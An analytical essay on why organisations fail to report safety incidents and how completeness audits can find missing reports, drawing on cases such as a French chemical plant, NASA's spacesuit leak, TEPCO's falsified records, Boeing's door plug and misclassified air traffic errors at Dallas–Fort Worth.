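When a plant operator or pilot reports an event internally, someone else decides what to tell the regulator. In May 2008, Etienne asked the safety representatives of all 240 French top-tier chemical plants, the category with the greatest accident hazards, how they would handle an incident. Of the 76 (32%) who replied, 66 (86.8%) said they would first assess it internally and then decide whether to report it to the inspectorate, 6 (7.9%) would report it immediately, and 4 (5.3%) would not report it.

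Someone has to judge whether the reporting duty covers an event, so an internal assessment is not necessarily evasive. However, it also gives managers time to consider things that have nothing to do with the law. One respondent said that he would "never again" report an incident and that his main concern was to avoid the cost of suspended production.

The survey probably overstates willingness to report. Two thirds of the plants did not reply, and the replies were about a hypothetical incident. A manager who tells a researcher that he would not report an incident may be admitting that he would commit a criminal offence.

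According to Etienne, two reviews of Britain's reporting rules found that firms underreported most events other than deaths, but the reviewers assumed that major hazard industries complied almost completely, presumably because inspectors knew those industries well. Some firms told the reviewers that the rules were too complicated. Others feared that reports would draw scrutiny from inspectors or put them at a disadvantage when bidding for contracts.

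### Two runaway reactions that stayed inside the company

The French plant that failed to report its two runaway reactions had this kind of close relationship with its inspectors. It employed about 350 people, made polymers, and belonged to an American group that Etienne calls "US Chem". It had received no formal notice or penalty in 15 years, and its records showed no incidents for about 20 years. Inspectors praised its hazard studies. The safety manager and the senior inspector, both engineers, had dealt with each other for six years and got on well.

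Both times, the agitator in the same vessel had stopped, and a catch tank and a gas scrubber kept the release small. If these safeguards had also failed, the plant could have released a large amount of toxic gas. The events exposed a design flaw that the engineers had apparently overlooked.

Managers replaced the damaged parts and restarted production. The safety expert from US Chem trained staff to find the root causes of incidents, but nobody followed up on the training. The managers then asked the head of Etienne's research team to work on a technical solution, but still did not inform the inspectorate, although they knew the law required them to.

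Optimism is one of several explanations Etienne considers, but it explains the silence of some staff at most, because the staff seem to have disagreed about what the events meant. Some saw them as proof that the safety system worked. If everyone had, the managers might never have considered reporting. But the managers asked outsiders to fix the problem, which they would hardly have done if they had believed that nothing was wrong.

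The safety manager's explanation that company standards required only internal reports fits how the plant treated other laws. The plant met or exceeded the legal requirements on major accidents, for which US Chem had detailed standards. US Chem's standards on water pollution were much vaguer, and the plant negotiated limits that suited its production. Its toxic air emissions were also above the limits, for which the inspectorate issued only recommendations.

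Etienne attributes the pattern to the managers' limited attention. Five auditors from the parent company spent a week at the plant every three months, and US Chem moved orders away from plants that missed production targets or broke corporate standards. State inspectors could not compete with this pressure for the managers' attention. Etienne therefore suggests that firms write external reporting into their own standards, as the Norwegian energy company Statoil did.

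This is probably the best-supported explanation, because it relies on how the plant treated several rules and not only on what one manager said. But the sister plant, which US Chem also owned, reported an event to its inspector. If both plants worked under the same standards, the standards cannot fully explain why only one reported.

The safety manager's other stated reason for staying silent was the production stop that followed. The inspector's superiors refused for a while to let the sister plant restart. But the stop came after the two runaway reactions, so it cannot be why the managers stayed silent about them.

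The managers may still have feared a shutdown more generally. Inspectors had become stricter since an explosion at a chemical plant in Toulouse killed about 30 people in 2001, and the plant could lose orders if production stopped. But shutdowns were rare. French authorities suspended production 96 times in 2007, or about once for every 530 establishments that needed a full licence. The risk after a reported runaway reaction may have been much higher, but the managers did not act as if they were terrified of discovery, since they left both events in a registry that the inspectorate could read.

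An operator eventually reported a third, almost identical event to the inspectorate. The safety manager argued that the plant had contained everything, and cited the sister plant's shutdown to justify his silence. The inspector imposed no penalty. Fear of a similar shutdown may have been a real reason for not reporting the third event, but for the first two it was a justification the manager found later.

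The simple economic model of reporting assumes that a silent firm still pays the full cost of the event, C, if the regulator finds out. Here, the firm faced neither a production stop nor even the small statutory fine after the late discovery. If managers can expect such treatment, silence is cheaper than reporting even when discovery is certain, and more inspections alone will not change that.

The last explanation for not filing reports is reputation. The plant had its own forum for residents and officials, and its managers preferred to deal with the public on their own terms. When the mayor considered holding a public meeting about safety, the director went to see him, and the mayor decided that the plant already communicated enough. The managers readily told inspectors about polluted land, unauthorised alterations and other minor problems. The senior inspector took this as a sign that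 the company was trying to be transparent.

Etienne concludes that a firm can build a reputation for openness by disclosing good news and minor problems, then protect that reputation by keeping quiet about serious ones. He infers this from the managers' behaviour, since none of them gave it as a reason. His conclusion would explain why a plant with so much goodwill did not report the two reactions. It also means that regular disclosure of minor problems is poor evidence that an inspector is hearing about major events.

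The inspectors had made themselves unusually dependent on the managers. Staff safety representatives regularly invited them to health and safety meetings, but the inspectors did not go. They also resisted repeated requests from the Ministry of Environment to keep more distance from the firms they inspected.

### Water in an astronaut's helmet

NASA's staff failed to investigate a leaking spacesuit in July 2013, even though they had no outside inspector to worry about. After his first spacewalk, on 9 July, the astronaut Luca Parmitano had between half a litre and a litre of water in his helmet, according to NASA's *International Space Station (ISS) EVA Suit Water Intrusion* (2013). Because he had been leaning forward in the airlock, the crew thought he had squeezed the water out of his drink bag, and the ground team accepted this explanation. They gave him a new bag, and nobody mentioned the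 water at the briefings for his next spacewalk.

On 16 July, 44 minutes into that spacewalk, Parmitano felt water on the back of his head. Mission control took 23 minutes to order him back. By the time he reached the airlock, water covered his eyes, nose and ears, his communications were unreliable, and he was feeling his way along his safety cable. The helmet contained between 1 and 1.5 litres. The water came from the suit's water separator, not the drink bag. Hansen's *ISS EVA 23 Lessons Learned* (2019), a later presentation by the chairman of the investigation board, explains that silica had blocked the separator's holes, which sent water into the ventilation system.

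The board identified five root causes, most of which help to explain why nobody investigated the earlier leak. One was a general belief that drink bags leak, although the board found no record of one leaking more than a few droplets during a spacewalk. Another was that staff had come to regard small amounts of water in helmets as normal, an example of normalisation of deviance. In August 2010, another suit had a blob of water the size of a golf ball in its helmet.

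Staff also saw the formal anomaly report as a burden. They expected it to set off a long investigation that would involve engineers and safety staff, interfere with preparations for the next spacewalk, and probably find nothing important. Many assumed managers would refuse any request for astronauts' time that was not for science, so they tended not to ask. The board warned that junior staff were in effect deciding which risks the whole programme would take.

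The belief that drink bags leaked made this burden seem much harder to justify. Suppose an investigation takes 200 hours of staff time. If someone thinks there is a one in ten chance of a serious fault, they expect to spend 2,000 hours for each fault found. That rises to 200,000 hours if they are nearly sure that the drink bag leaked and put the chance at one in 1,000. A quicker process might have led the team to investigate even a weak suspicion.

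Hansen told reporters that nobody had hidden anything and that the team had not understood how serious the leak was, according to Universe Today. He was the space station's chief engineer at the time, so he was not a complete outsider, but the board's interviews and recordings of mission control conversations support his account. That makes his account better evidence than most explanations people give after an accident. The board's claim that an investigation would most likely have found the fault is less certain, because the board already knew what to look for.

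NASA's board also found weaknesses in how staff filed nonconformance reports on spacesuits. The office that managed spacewalks decided whether to open a report on a spacesuit fault in orbit, whereas safety staff made that decision for most comparable station equipment. The board found no evidence that this had caused a problem but considered it a conflict of interest. In a small sample of reports, it found that staff had applied the criteria inconsistently and sometimes assigned similar faults to different failure modes or to none, which made trends harder to see.

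The board recommended that staff document and investigate every case of free water in a suit. Such a rule leaves less room for a plausible but wrong explanation. *ISS EVA80 EMU Water in the Helmet Failure and Associated Analytical Response* reports that NASA investigated after a crew found a thin film of water 8 to 10 inches across in a helmet in March 2022. By then everyone knew what had happened to Parmitano, so it is unclear how much the rule influenced the decision to investigate.

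### Cracks that TEPCO kept out of its records

In August 2002, Japan's nuclear regulator announced that it suspected Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) of falsifying inspection and repair records in 29 cases, some from the 1980s. Many involved cracks in parts inside the reactors, including the shroud, a steel cylinder around the core. TEPCO's own inspections had found cracks that staff then left out of the records or misrepresented.

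Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected reactors at Fukushima Daiichi for General Electric, alerted the Japanese government to this in 2000. The regulator had not discovered it from TEPCO's reports. The matter became public two years later. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks. Investigators also learned that staff at Fukushima Daiichi had pumped air into a reactor's containment vessel in the early 1990s to make it pass an official leak test.

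TEPCO's engineers seem to have believed that the cracks were not dangerous and that reporting them would lead to long, unnecessary shutdowns. Japanese rules then had no clear standard for how much cracking an operating reactor could tolerate, so a report could lead to expensive repairs even if the reactor was safe. In 2003, Japan introduced such standards and made operators' own inspections a legal duty. This removed one reason for concealment, although engineers are not entitled to falsify records because they sincerely believe a rule is pointless.

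The two cases call for different remedies. A simpler anomaly report might well have helped NASA, whose staff discussed the water openly but thought they knew where it came from. It would have done little at TEPCO, where staff had decided to hide the cracks from the regulator, which needed evidence from someone outside the company's control, such as a contractor. Still, engineers at both organisations had persuaded themselves that a defect was harmless, and that belief may make concealment easier.

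### Where the reports stopped

The table sorts these causes by the step of the reporting chain at which they mainly acted.

| Step | What went wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Nobody perceived the event correctly | A pilot underestimated the bank angle |
| Recognition | A harmless outcome or a familiar explanation made the event seem unimportant | Dutch operators' corrected mistakes; water that NASA staff blamed on a drink bag |
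| Internal record | Shame, lack of time or a burdensome process discouraged people from making an entry | Pilots' poor manual flying; NASA's anomaly reports |
| Sending | Company standards, production or reputation mattered more than the legal duty | The French plant's runaway reactions |
| Description | People protected themselves or the company by leaving things out | Pilots' two-line reports; TEPCO's inspection records |

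Most of the reasons individuals gave concern recognition, which agrees with what American hospital staff told federal inspectors. This does not prove that failures of recognition account for most unfiled reports. Nobody can explain why they failed to report an event they never noticed, and it is easier to admit to a misjudgement than to a deception. Some failures to record an event also go unexplained, as when Boeing workers made no record of removing a door plug that later blew out in flight.

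Researchers can test a stated reason for not reporting only if they have something to compare it with. Etienne had the dates, and NASA's board had recordings. Without the date of the shutdown at the sister plant, the safety manager's explanation would have looked like strong evidence that harsh inspectors discourage reporting. Surveys that only count such reasons may measure which excuses people find most acceptable.

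Another problem with case studies is that many unreported events become known only because of a later disaster or a whistleblower. Before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, for example, the site had eight similar incidents. Staff investigated only two of them and did not report three. Nobody knows how many refineries had similar incidents, reported none of them and never exploded. The French plant is a partial exception, because its own managers told the researchers about the events. But a plant that lets researchers in is probably more open than most.

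These cases show how a motive can stop a report, but not how often it does. To find out which motives matter most, researchers would need to compare organisations that had similar events but made different choices about reporting. US Chem's two French plants would have been a good place to start, since they shared an owner and were subject to the same national law, but only one called the inspector.

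## How inspection and audit find missing reports

An inspector who reads every report a company has filed can find late, vague or false reports, but not missing ones. The inspector starts from each report and checks the event it describes, so unreported events never come up.

In a completeness test, the auditor works in the opposite direction, starting from independent evidence of events and checking whether each has a report. Financial auditors do something similar when they suspect hidden debts. They collect invoices from the company's suppliers and check that each one appears in the ledger, because they cannot find omitted debts by examining the ledger alone.

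Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an American nuclear plant reports failures of its safety pumps. She lists a year's repair orders for the pumps, adds any seals and bearings that left the storeroom without a repair order, and sets aside the routine maintenance. For each remaining job, she looks for an internal record and then an external report. If there is no internal record, reporting failed at one of its first three steps. If there is an internal record but no external report, someone misjudged the event or failed to send the report. She then has to ask the staff about each gap, because some of the failures may not have been reportable, for example if a backup pump was working and available.

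In other industries, the auditor can start from medical files, insurance claims or the fire brigade's log of emergency calls. HHS OIG's chart reviews tested the completeness of reporting on a national scale. The evidence should come from someone who had no reason to leave the event out. Comparing TEPCO's inspection records with its reports would not have revealed the cracks, because staff had kept them out of both.

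### The chance of finding an omission

An auditor usually has time to examine only a sample of jobs. Let q be the share of jobs with an omission, and d the chance that the auditor spots an omission in a job she examines. Each job then reveals an omission with probability qd, and the chance that a random sample of n jobs reveals at least one is

1 − (1 − qd)^n.

If 1% of jobs have a missing report and an auditor spots half of those she comes across, she has a 26% chance of finding at least one in a sample of 60 jobs. She would need to examine about 600 jobs to have a 95% chance. If she reads only filed reports, she has no chance of finding a missing one, however large the sample.

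An auditor with good enough evidence to spot every omission needs to check about 300 jobs instead of 600. Choosing the right jobs reduces the work even more. If she knows of a type of repair where 10% of jobs have an omission, checking 60 of those jobs gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one, even if she spots only half of the omissions. But she then learns little about how common omissions are in the rest of the plant.

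A clean result may mean little. If the auditor spots half of all omissions and finds none in 60 jobs, then by the formula omissions could still affect almost 10% of jobs. She will rarely know d, but two auditors who examine the same jobs separately can estimate it from the overlap between their findings, as in capture–recapture. The formula also assumes that she samples from all the jobs. If one night shift makes every omission and she examines only daytime work, she will find nothing.

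### A door plug with no removal record

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a three-month-old Boeing 737-9 as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an emergency exit. Four bolts should have stopped it from sliding upwards, but they were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, traced the missing bolts to a repair for which nobody had made the required record (*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*, 2025).

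The fuselage arrived at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, with the plug and its bolts in place. Boeing staff then found five faulty rivets beside the plug and wrote a nonconformance report. Spirit AeroSystems, which had supplied the fuselage, was responsible for the repair. On 6 September 2023, a Spirit mechanic recorded that he had replaced the rivets. Boeing's quality staff noted the same day that the rivets were "just painted over". According to Spirit, the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another one. Two days later, Spirit declared the rivets acceptable, but on 11 September Boeing insisted on new ones. Boeing's staff caught the false entry quickly because they could compare the record with the rivets.

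To replace the rivets, workers had to remove the four bolts and open the plug. Boeing's rules required a removal record for this, an internal document that lists every step needed to restore the part and the inspections that must follow. On 17 September, staff wrote in the log they used to resolve production problems, "If removal needed, a removal needs to [be] written first." According to an entry at seven the next morning, the door manager said a mechanic was opening the door. The plug was open by late morning, but no one had made a removal record.

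Several people saw the open plug. That evening, a technician from another team found it lying on a stand he had to move, so he pulled it up with a strap and left it hanging. Someone closed it on the evening of 19 September, when nobody from the door team, the only people allowed to close it, was on duty. A photograph that Boeing staff exchanged at about 18:39, while discussing how to refit the interior, shows the closed plug with no bolts in the three visible positions.

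The NTSB never established who opened or closed the plug. All 24 members of the door team gave statements, and none admitted to knowing. In June 2024, a senior Boeing executive told reporters that the crew who move aircraft out of the factory had closed the plug, but at the NTSB's hearing in August she accepted that the interviews did not identify who had done it. Boeing kept the factory's security camera recordings for only 30 days, so the NTSB could not use them to find out.

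The NTSB did not know who opened the plug, so it could not determine why that person made no record. It did find conditions that made the omission more likely. The instruction on removals was more than 50 pages long, linked to several other documents, and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. The one team member who regularly opened door plugs had about 25 years' experience with 737 doors and was on leave on both days. The four other members the NTSB interviewed had less than two years' experience with these doors and had never opened a plug. Boeing trained them on the job, mostly in routine tasks, and opening a plug was rare. From 2022 until the accident aircraft reached the factory, Boeing had records of plugs being opened on only six aircraft there, while it was building at least 30 a month.

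Ignorance of the rule only partly explains the missing record. All five of these team members had made removal records before, and even the least experienced understood that removing hardware from a finished installation generally required one. Someone had also written a reminder in the log the evening before. The mechanic may not have seen the reminder, may have misread the instruction's exceptions, or may have expected a colleague to make the record. Fear of missing a deadline may also have contributed, although most production staff the NTSB interviewed did not consider the pressure excessive. The NTSB had planned a wider survey of Boeing's safety culture but cancelled it after a seven-week strike, because the answers would no longer have reflected conditions in September 2023.

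The removal record would have triggered an inspection of the closed plug. On 20 September, a quality inspector gave the final approval for the job that included the rivets. She later said that this involved only checking that someone had signed off each documented step of the rivet repair, not looking at the aircraft. Those documents contained no record that anyone had opened the plug, so she had no reason to ask about bolts, and wall panels already covered the area.

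The NTSB says another inspection might have revealed the missing bolts. Boeing uses a mark called a short stamp to show which parts of a job workers have postponed. If staff had applied it correctly to this job, an inspector would have had to look again for defects around the plug, including empty holes.

A completeness test could have shown that the record was missing well before the accident, if an auditor had searched the production log for entries about opening or removing parts and then looked for matching removal records. Boeing's own search in January 2024 found 62 documented occasions since 2018, involving 28 aircraft, on which staff had opened or fully removed a door plug, and each had a removal record. However, this kind of search cannot find an opening that left no paperwork.

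After the accident, airlines inspected almost all of the 171 similar aircraft that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had grounded, and found the bolts in place. Missing bolts were therefore rare, but missing records may have been more common, because a mechanic can put the bolts back and forget the paperwork.

### Eleven revisions and 68 findings

Boeing had known for years that staff had trouble with the removal instruction. It substantially revised the instruction 11 times between 2013 and 2023. One executive told the NTSB that each time staff failed to follow it, the company tried to clarify it or add to it, which made it steadily more complex. Boeing also sent 12 alerts about removals between 2020 and 2023. One reminded all employees of the documentation requirements on 24 July 2023, eight weeks before someone opened the plug without documenting it.

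The FAA knew of the problem too. From 2018 to 2023, 16 compliance issues involved the removal instruction. Boeing disclosed nine of them, and the FAA raised the other seven. Half of the 16 concerned the 737 production line, and one involved a wing panel that had come off in flight. The FAA accepted each of Boeing's remedies, but the omissions continued.

The FAA's 76 audits at Renton from October 2022 to September 2023 produced 68 alleged violations. Of the 68, 33 concerned control of the manufacturing process and 10 concerned control of documents, but none cited the removal instruction. Inspectors sorted their findings into broad categories, so they may have come across a missing removal record without citing the instruction. As a result, nobody could see from a year of audits that the same instruction kept causing problems.

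The FAA's method of planning audits did not make up for this. It rated the Renton factory as high risk, but the factory's size and output alone guaranteed that rating. None of the inspectors interviewed knew how the rating system determined what they should examine. The FAA also normally destroyed its compliance records five years after closing a case, so an inspector in 2023 could no longer consult the records of many early cases. The NTSB named the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audit planning as a contributing cause of the accident.

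Better audits might not have prevented it. Even if ten of the 68 findings had cited the removal instruction, Boeing might well have responded with a twelfth revision and another alert, and the FAA had accepted such remedies before. The inspectors would also have needed to check whether the earlier remedies had worked, as the NTSB later recommended.

### What Boeing and the FAA have changed

Boeing revised the removal instruction again in June 2024 and gave staff further training on when to make a record. Only people with this training can now start a record in its production software. This should reduce badly written records, but it could cause new omissions, because a mechanic without the training has to find a colleague who has it. New door team members must now watch each listed task, do it with help, and do it ten times under supervision.

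A planned redesign of the plug relies much less on paperwork. Cords will keep the removed bolts hanging in plain sight, and workers will not be able to fit the wall panels until extra locking devices are in place. A mechanic could still forget to make the removal record, but colleagues would probably see the loose bolts. In May 2025, Boeing expected to fit the design to new aircraft in 2026, once the FAA had certified it.

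The FAA put more inspectors in the factories, set out to hire more than 15 others, and limited 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month until October 2025. It has since allowed Boeing to raise production from 42 to 47 a month, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production*. In January 2026, Boeing paid a $3.1 million fine for violations between September 2023 and February 2024, some of them related to the door plug accident. Infobae's *Boeing pagó una multa de USD 3,1 millones por fallas de seguridad* (2026) reports that this was the maximum the law allowed, and that Senator Richard Blumenthal said Boeing could easily absorb it as a cost of doing business.

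In July 2026, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Since September 2025, Boeing and the FAA had issued them in alternate weeks, and the FAA (2026) said that over eight months both had comparable findings about production quality. The comparison is useful because both inspected aircraft from the same production lines, but if both relied on the same production records, both would have missed a part removed without a record and their findings would still have agreed. The FAA says its inspectors will now spend more time on earlier stages of production, where they have a better chance of seeing such work before wall panels cover it.

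A two-year audit by the transportation department's inspector general, published in October 2024, also found weaknesses in the FAA's audit planning, similar to those the NTSB identified. The inspector general has since opened another audit on the oversight of aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

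### Defective parts that caused no event

The nuclear industry has a similar problem with defective parts, which Part 21 can require firms to report even before they fail in service. In March 2011, the NRC's inspector general published *Audit of NRC's Implementation of 10 CFR Part 21* (2011). David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, summarised it the next day in *Inspector General Faults NRC for Not Enforcing Safety Regulations* (2011). The NRC was supposed to make sure that plant owners reported such defects, specify which defects counted, and carry out inspections to enforce the rule. Lochbaum wrote that the inspector general had found serious gaps in that enforcement.

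One difficulty was the overlap between Part 21 and the rules on reporting events. A reactor operator can meet its duty under Part 21 by reporting a defect under the event rules. Some operators took this to mean that they did not have to report a defect unless it had caused a reportable event. Suppose a plant finds that a batch of new relays has the wrong springs and sends them back. No event has occurred, but other plants may have installed the same relays, and an inspector will not learn of the defect from event reports.

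To test whether defect reports are complete, an inspector would start from rejected deliveries, returned parts and nonconformance reports, and check whether someone evaluated each one within the 60 days that Part 21 normally allows. The inspector can also use the supplier's sales list. If the supplier sold a relay to ten plants and one of them reports a defect, the inspector can ask the other nine what they found.

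The first recommendation from the NRC Office of the Inspector General was to revise Part 21 itself. The office closed the last of its recommendations in 2018 after reviewing the agency's response. Closing a recommendation means that the office accepted the response, but it isn't evidence that operators report more of their defects.

### Auditing injury logs

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety in the United States, has audited employers' injury logs. It was auditing about 250 of some 130,000 workplaces in hazardous industries each year, according to *Enhancing OSHA's Records Audit Process Could Improve the Accuracy of Worker Injury and Illness Data* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. At that rate, a workplace could expect an audit about once in 520 years. So few audits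 may be enough to estimate how accurate the logs are nationally, but they give an employer little reason to fear that unrecorded injuries will be found.

OSHA did not always require its inspectors to interview workers, although workers were the only source of information that did not come from the employer. Inspectors who did interview workers did so about two years after the injuries, when many of the workers had left. Inspectors were therefore unlikely to find an injury that the employer had kept out of all its records.

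Medical files are a better source, but employers can influence them too. More than a third of the health practitioners GAO surveyed said employers or workers had pressured them to give too little treatment so that an injury would not have to go in the log. This can work because American rules usually exempt injuries that need only first aid. If a company clinic closes a cut with adhesive strips, the employer can leave it out of the log, but stitches would make it recordable. An auditor who compared the clinic's files with the log would find no discrepancy. To discover the undertreatment, the auditor would have to ask the worker or have another doctor judge whether the cut needed stitches.

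### Audits that would pass either way

Investigators often blame poor auditing after an accident. In *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) examined what investigators mean by this by analysing claims in accident reports about how things would have gone if the audits had been different. They note that organisations rely heavily on safety audits, but comparatively few researchers have studied how well audits work.

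Like other disaster case studies, accident reports leave out equally poor audits that had no consequences and good audits that prevented an accident. They also rely on hindsight. In 2023, FAA inspectors had to worry about misplaced tools, debris in aircraft and poorly trained workers as well as removal records, and it seems obvious only after the door plug accident that they should have concentrated on the records.

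Before relying on an audit, a regulator can ask what the auditor would have seen if a report had been missing. Rae and Alexander, in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance even when it is unwarranted. The final approval of the rivet job is an example, because the inspector would have signed the same form whether the plug had four bolts or none. In the detection formula, this is an audit with d equal to zero, and it gives the same clean result however many omissions there are. One way to test for this is to remove a few records from a copy of the file and see whether the auditor notices.

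Auditors may also have reasons not to look too closely. On the podcast The Safety of Work, Hutchinson described audits as highly political, with "a lot of vested power and conflicting interests". Two cases support him. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became more honest once the plants no longer chose and paid them. In one of the violations behind Boeing's fine, according to Infobae, a Boeing employee pressed a colleague who certified aircraft on the FAA's behalf to approve a 737 MAX to keep to the delivery schedule, although the colleague had already found that it did not meet the standards. The Boeing case also shows that even a well-placed inspector who finds a problem can have difficulty acting on it.

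### Whistleblowers, bystanders and the fire brigade

Some omissions leave no evidence for an auditor to find, but people may still know about them, as the contractor's inspector who exposed TEPCO did. After the door plug accident, the head of the FAA encouraged whistleblowers to come forward, and the agency investigated every complaint it received.

Whistleblowers can report things that no document contains, but only if they are willing to take the risk. Most of the Boeing production staff the NTSB interviewed were comfortable taking concerns to their managers, but few had used the formal reporting programmes. One leader on the door team did not trust the programmes to be anonymous, and felt at risk of reprisal while the company was trying to find out who had opened the door plug. The NTSB noted that anyone who knew might have kept quiet for fear of reprisal.

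Companies can also fail to act on staff reports. Boeing employees filed 35 internal reports about the removal instruction between January 2019 and April 2024, and the company was still investigating ten of them at the end of that period. An outside auditor could have used these reports to choose which jobs to check, and they would have been a much better guide than a random sample, although some were filed after the accident.

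People harmed by an event can report it too, and they usually have less to lose than employees. A patient can complain about the wrong drug, and a neighbour can call the authorities about a cloud of gas. But they mostly notice harm; all 171 passengers on flight 1282 knew about the accident at once, but nobody seems to have noticed the door plug moving upwards by fractions of an inch on earlier flights.

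A legislature can also require a second party with no stake in keeping the event quiet to report it. California already requires fire and police agencies that respond to a workplace accident to notify Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety regulator, of serious injuries, illnesses and deaths. Assembly Bill 2321 adds "serious exposures" from 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The agencies must immediately telephone Cal/OSHA and notify the county's district attorney. A district attorney could therefore learn of a toxic gas leak even if nobody went to hospital.

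The new duty makes it riskier for employers not to report, so a smaller fine should be enough to make them do so. Because employers must still report events themselves, the notifications will also give Cal/OSHA an independent list for testing whether employers' reports are complete. An inspector can take each call from a fire brigade and check whether the employer reported the same exposure.

How much the law adds will depend on how often someone calls the emergency services. Suppose employers report 60% of serious exposures, fire brigades report 60% of those they attend, and the two reports are independent. Cal/OSHA would learn of 84% of serious exposures if fire brigades attended all of them, and 72% if they attended half. The real gain is probably smaller, because a large leak makes both a fire brigade visit and an employer report more likely.

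The law also leaves "serious exposure" undefined, so a fire officer has to make the kind of judgement that nurses and pilots often get wrong. Some employers may assume that the fire brigade's call has dealt with the matter, though the National Law Review warns them not to. Others may hesitate to call for help if they know the call could reach a prosecutor. If a plant handles a leak with its own emergency team, the fire brigade has nothing to report.

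## Automatic records, and what still depends on people

A gas detector can register a leak even if nobody calls the fire brigade. Automatic systems can detect events and record them internally, the steps of the reporting chain where auditors find it hardest to discover an omission. People still have to decide how much gas sets off an alarm, keep the data, read the alarms, judge whether the law covers the leak, and send the report.

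### Flight data and pilots' accounts

Airliners continuously record measurements such as speed, height and bank angle. In flight-data monitoring, an airline's software compares these recordings with set limits, and an analyst checks the flights that exceed one. The software could flag a steep bank that the pilot had underestimated, but the recording would not show why it happened. So airlines also ask pilots for air safety reports, which, according to Nichanian, Li and Braithwaite, give the flight conditions and a written description of the event.

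Such a report can be compulsory after an advisory from the collision-avoidance system, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, used radar data from nine million flight hours to check whether pilots obeyed these advisories. They classified 38% as followed and 58% as either not followed or flown in the opposite direction. Compliance was higher when they checked the aircraft's movement 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots still flew almost a third of advisories incorrectly.

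Pilots themselves described far fewer failures. In the *TCAS RA Survey*, which covered the five years to 2017, about 15% of pilots who had received an advisory said they had been in an event where the crew did not follow it. The radar study counted advisories and the survey counted pilots, so the figures are not directly comparable. But a pilot who has had several advisories has had several chances to be in such an event, which should raise the survey figure. Some pilots may have forgotten or preferred not to say. Others may have thought they had followed an advisory when they had responded too slowly or too gently, which a survey cannot detect.

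### Managers who chose the radar data

Managers at the approach control facility for Dallas–Fort Worth airport had recordings of almost everything but still misreported many events. Controllers there normally had to keep aircraft at least three miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If two aircraft came too close, managers had to decide whether the controller had made an "operational error", the pilot had caused a "pilot deviation", or both. They closed a case as a "non-event" if they found that the aircraft had stayed far enough apart.

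Between November 2005 and July 2007, managers misclassified 62 events for which controllers were at least partly responsible, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Alleged Cover-up of Operational Errors at DFW TRACON* (2008). They recorded 39 as pilot deviations and 23 as non-events. Fifty-two of the 62 were operational errors, including 15 in the two most serious categories.

The facility had three radar sensors, whose measurements of the same event could differ by up to 300 feet. Managers often used a sensor that showed the aircraft far enough apart instead of the one that fed the controller's screen. They also closed some cases on the grounds that the controller and pilots had coordinated beforehand, although the voice and radar recordings showed that they coordinated only after the aircraft had come too close.

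The inspector general found compelling evidence that the misclassification was intentional, but could not establish a motive. Two managers said they saw their job as finding a way, within the rules, to avoid blaming the controller. From March to July 2007, 25% of the pilot deviations they declared should have been classified as operational errors, compared with about 3% at similar facilities. They had ignored regional investigators who told them that some of the cases were obvious errors.

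Whistleblowers revealed the case, as they had an earlier one at the same facility. In the earlier case, supervisors had since 1996 relied on controllers to say whether they had made an error, instead of replaying the radar data. After the inspector general exposed this in 2005, managers began to replay the data but misclassified what they saw. The FAA had promised two years of unannounced checks, but made the last one in June 2005. It then relied on remote reviews and a worksheet in which the facility declared itself in "100% compliance". The facility's quality manager also reported to the managers whose figures he was supposed to check.

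The problem was much rarer elsewhere. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Process for Reporting and Investigating Operational Errors* (2009) found three misclassified events among 372 at 13 other facilities. It projected that facilities outside Dallas had wrongly blamed pilots for between one and seven operational errors in all of fiscal year 2007. That projection may be too low, because the earlier investigation had found 14 such cases outside Dallas in less than five months. By either count, most managers seem to have classified events properly when they had no special reason to do otherwise.

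However, the 2009 audit found that facilities discovered more errors when someone checked their work. Approach facilities had to review two hours of their own radar data each month. In the six months before FAA headquarters began unannounced checks of these reviews, the facilities reported no operational errors from them. In the first three months afterwards, they reported 10, plus three minor losses of separation. The increase is more likely to have come from staff looking harder at the same kind of data than from air traffic control becoming less safe at that moment.

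### Software that finds more than staff can read

After the 2008 report, the FAA removed the facility's manager and assistant manager from their posts, started unannounced audits, and sped up the rollout of automatic detection at Dallas–Fort Worth, according to Quality Digest. The new software, the Traffic Analysis and Review Program (TARP), compares the distance between aircraft with the required minimum. High-altitude control centres had used automatic detection for years, but approach facilities had relied on controllers to report their own errors.

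TARP can detect a shortfall in separation of a hundredth of a mile, and managers worried that its alerts would overwhelm them. By 2013, it was running at approach facilities and airport towers, but FAA staff investigated only alerts in which less than 70% of the required separation remained, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013). Where the minimum was three miles, they would investigate two aircraft that came within two miles of each other, but not two that came no closer than 2.5 miles.

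The FAA estimated that reviewing the data from all facilities would add 600 to 900 reports a day. It had 16 people for this work, so each would have to review 38 to 56 reports a day, or one every 9 to 13 minutes if they did nothing else for eight hours. In 2012, partly because of the Dallas case, the FAA had moved investigations from the facilities to three regional offices. This took the decision away from managers with an interest in the result, but it also meant that these 16 people, some of whom might not know the local airspace, replaced at least 300 part-time investigators. The FAA planned to hire more.

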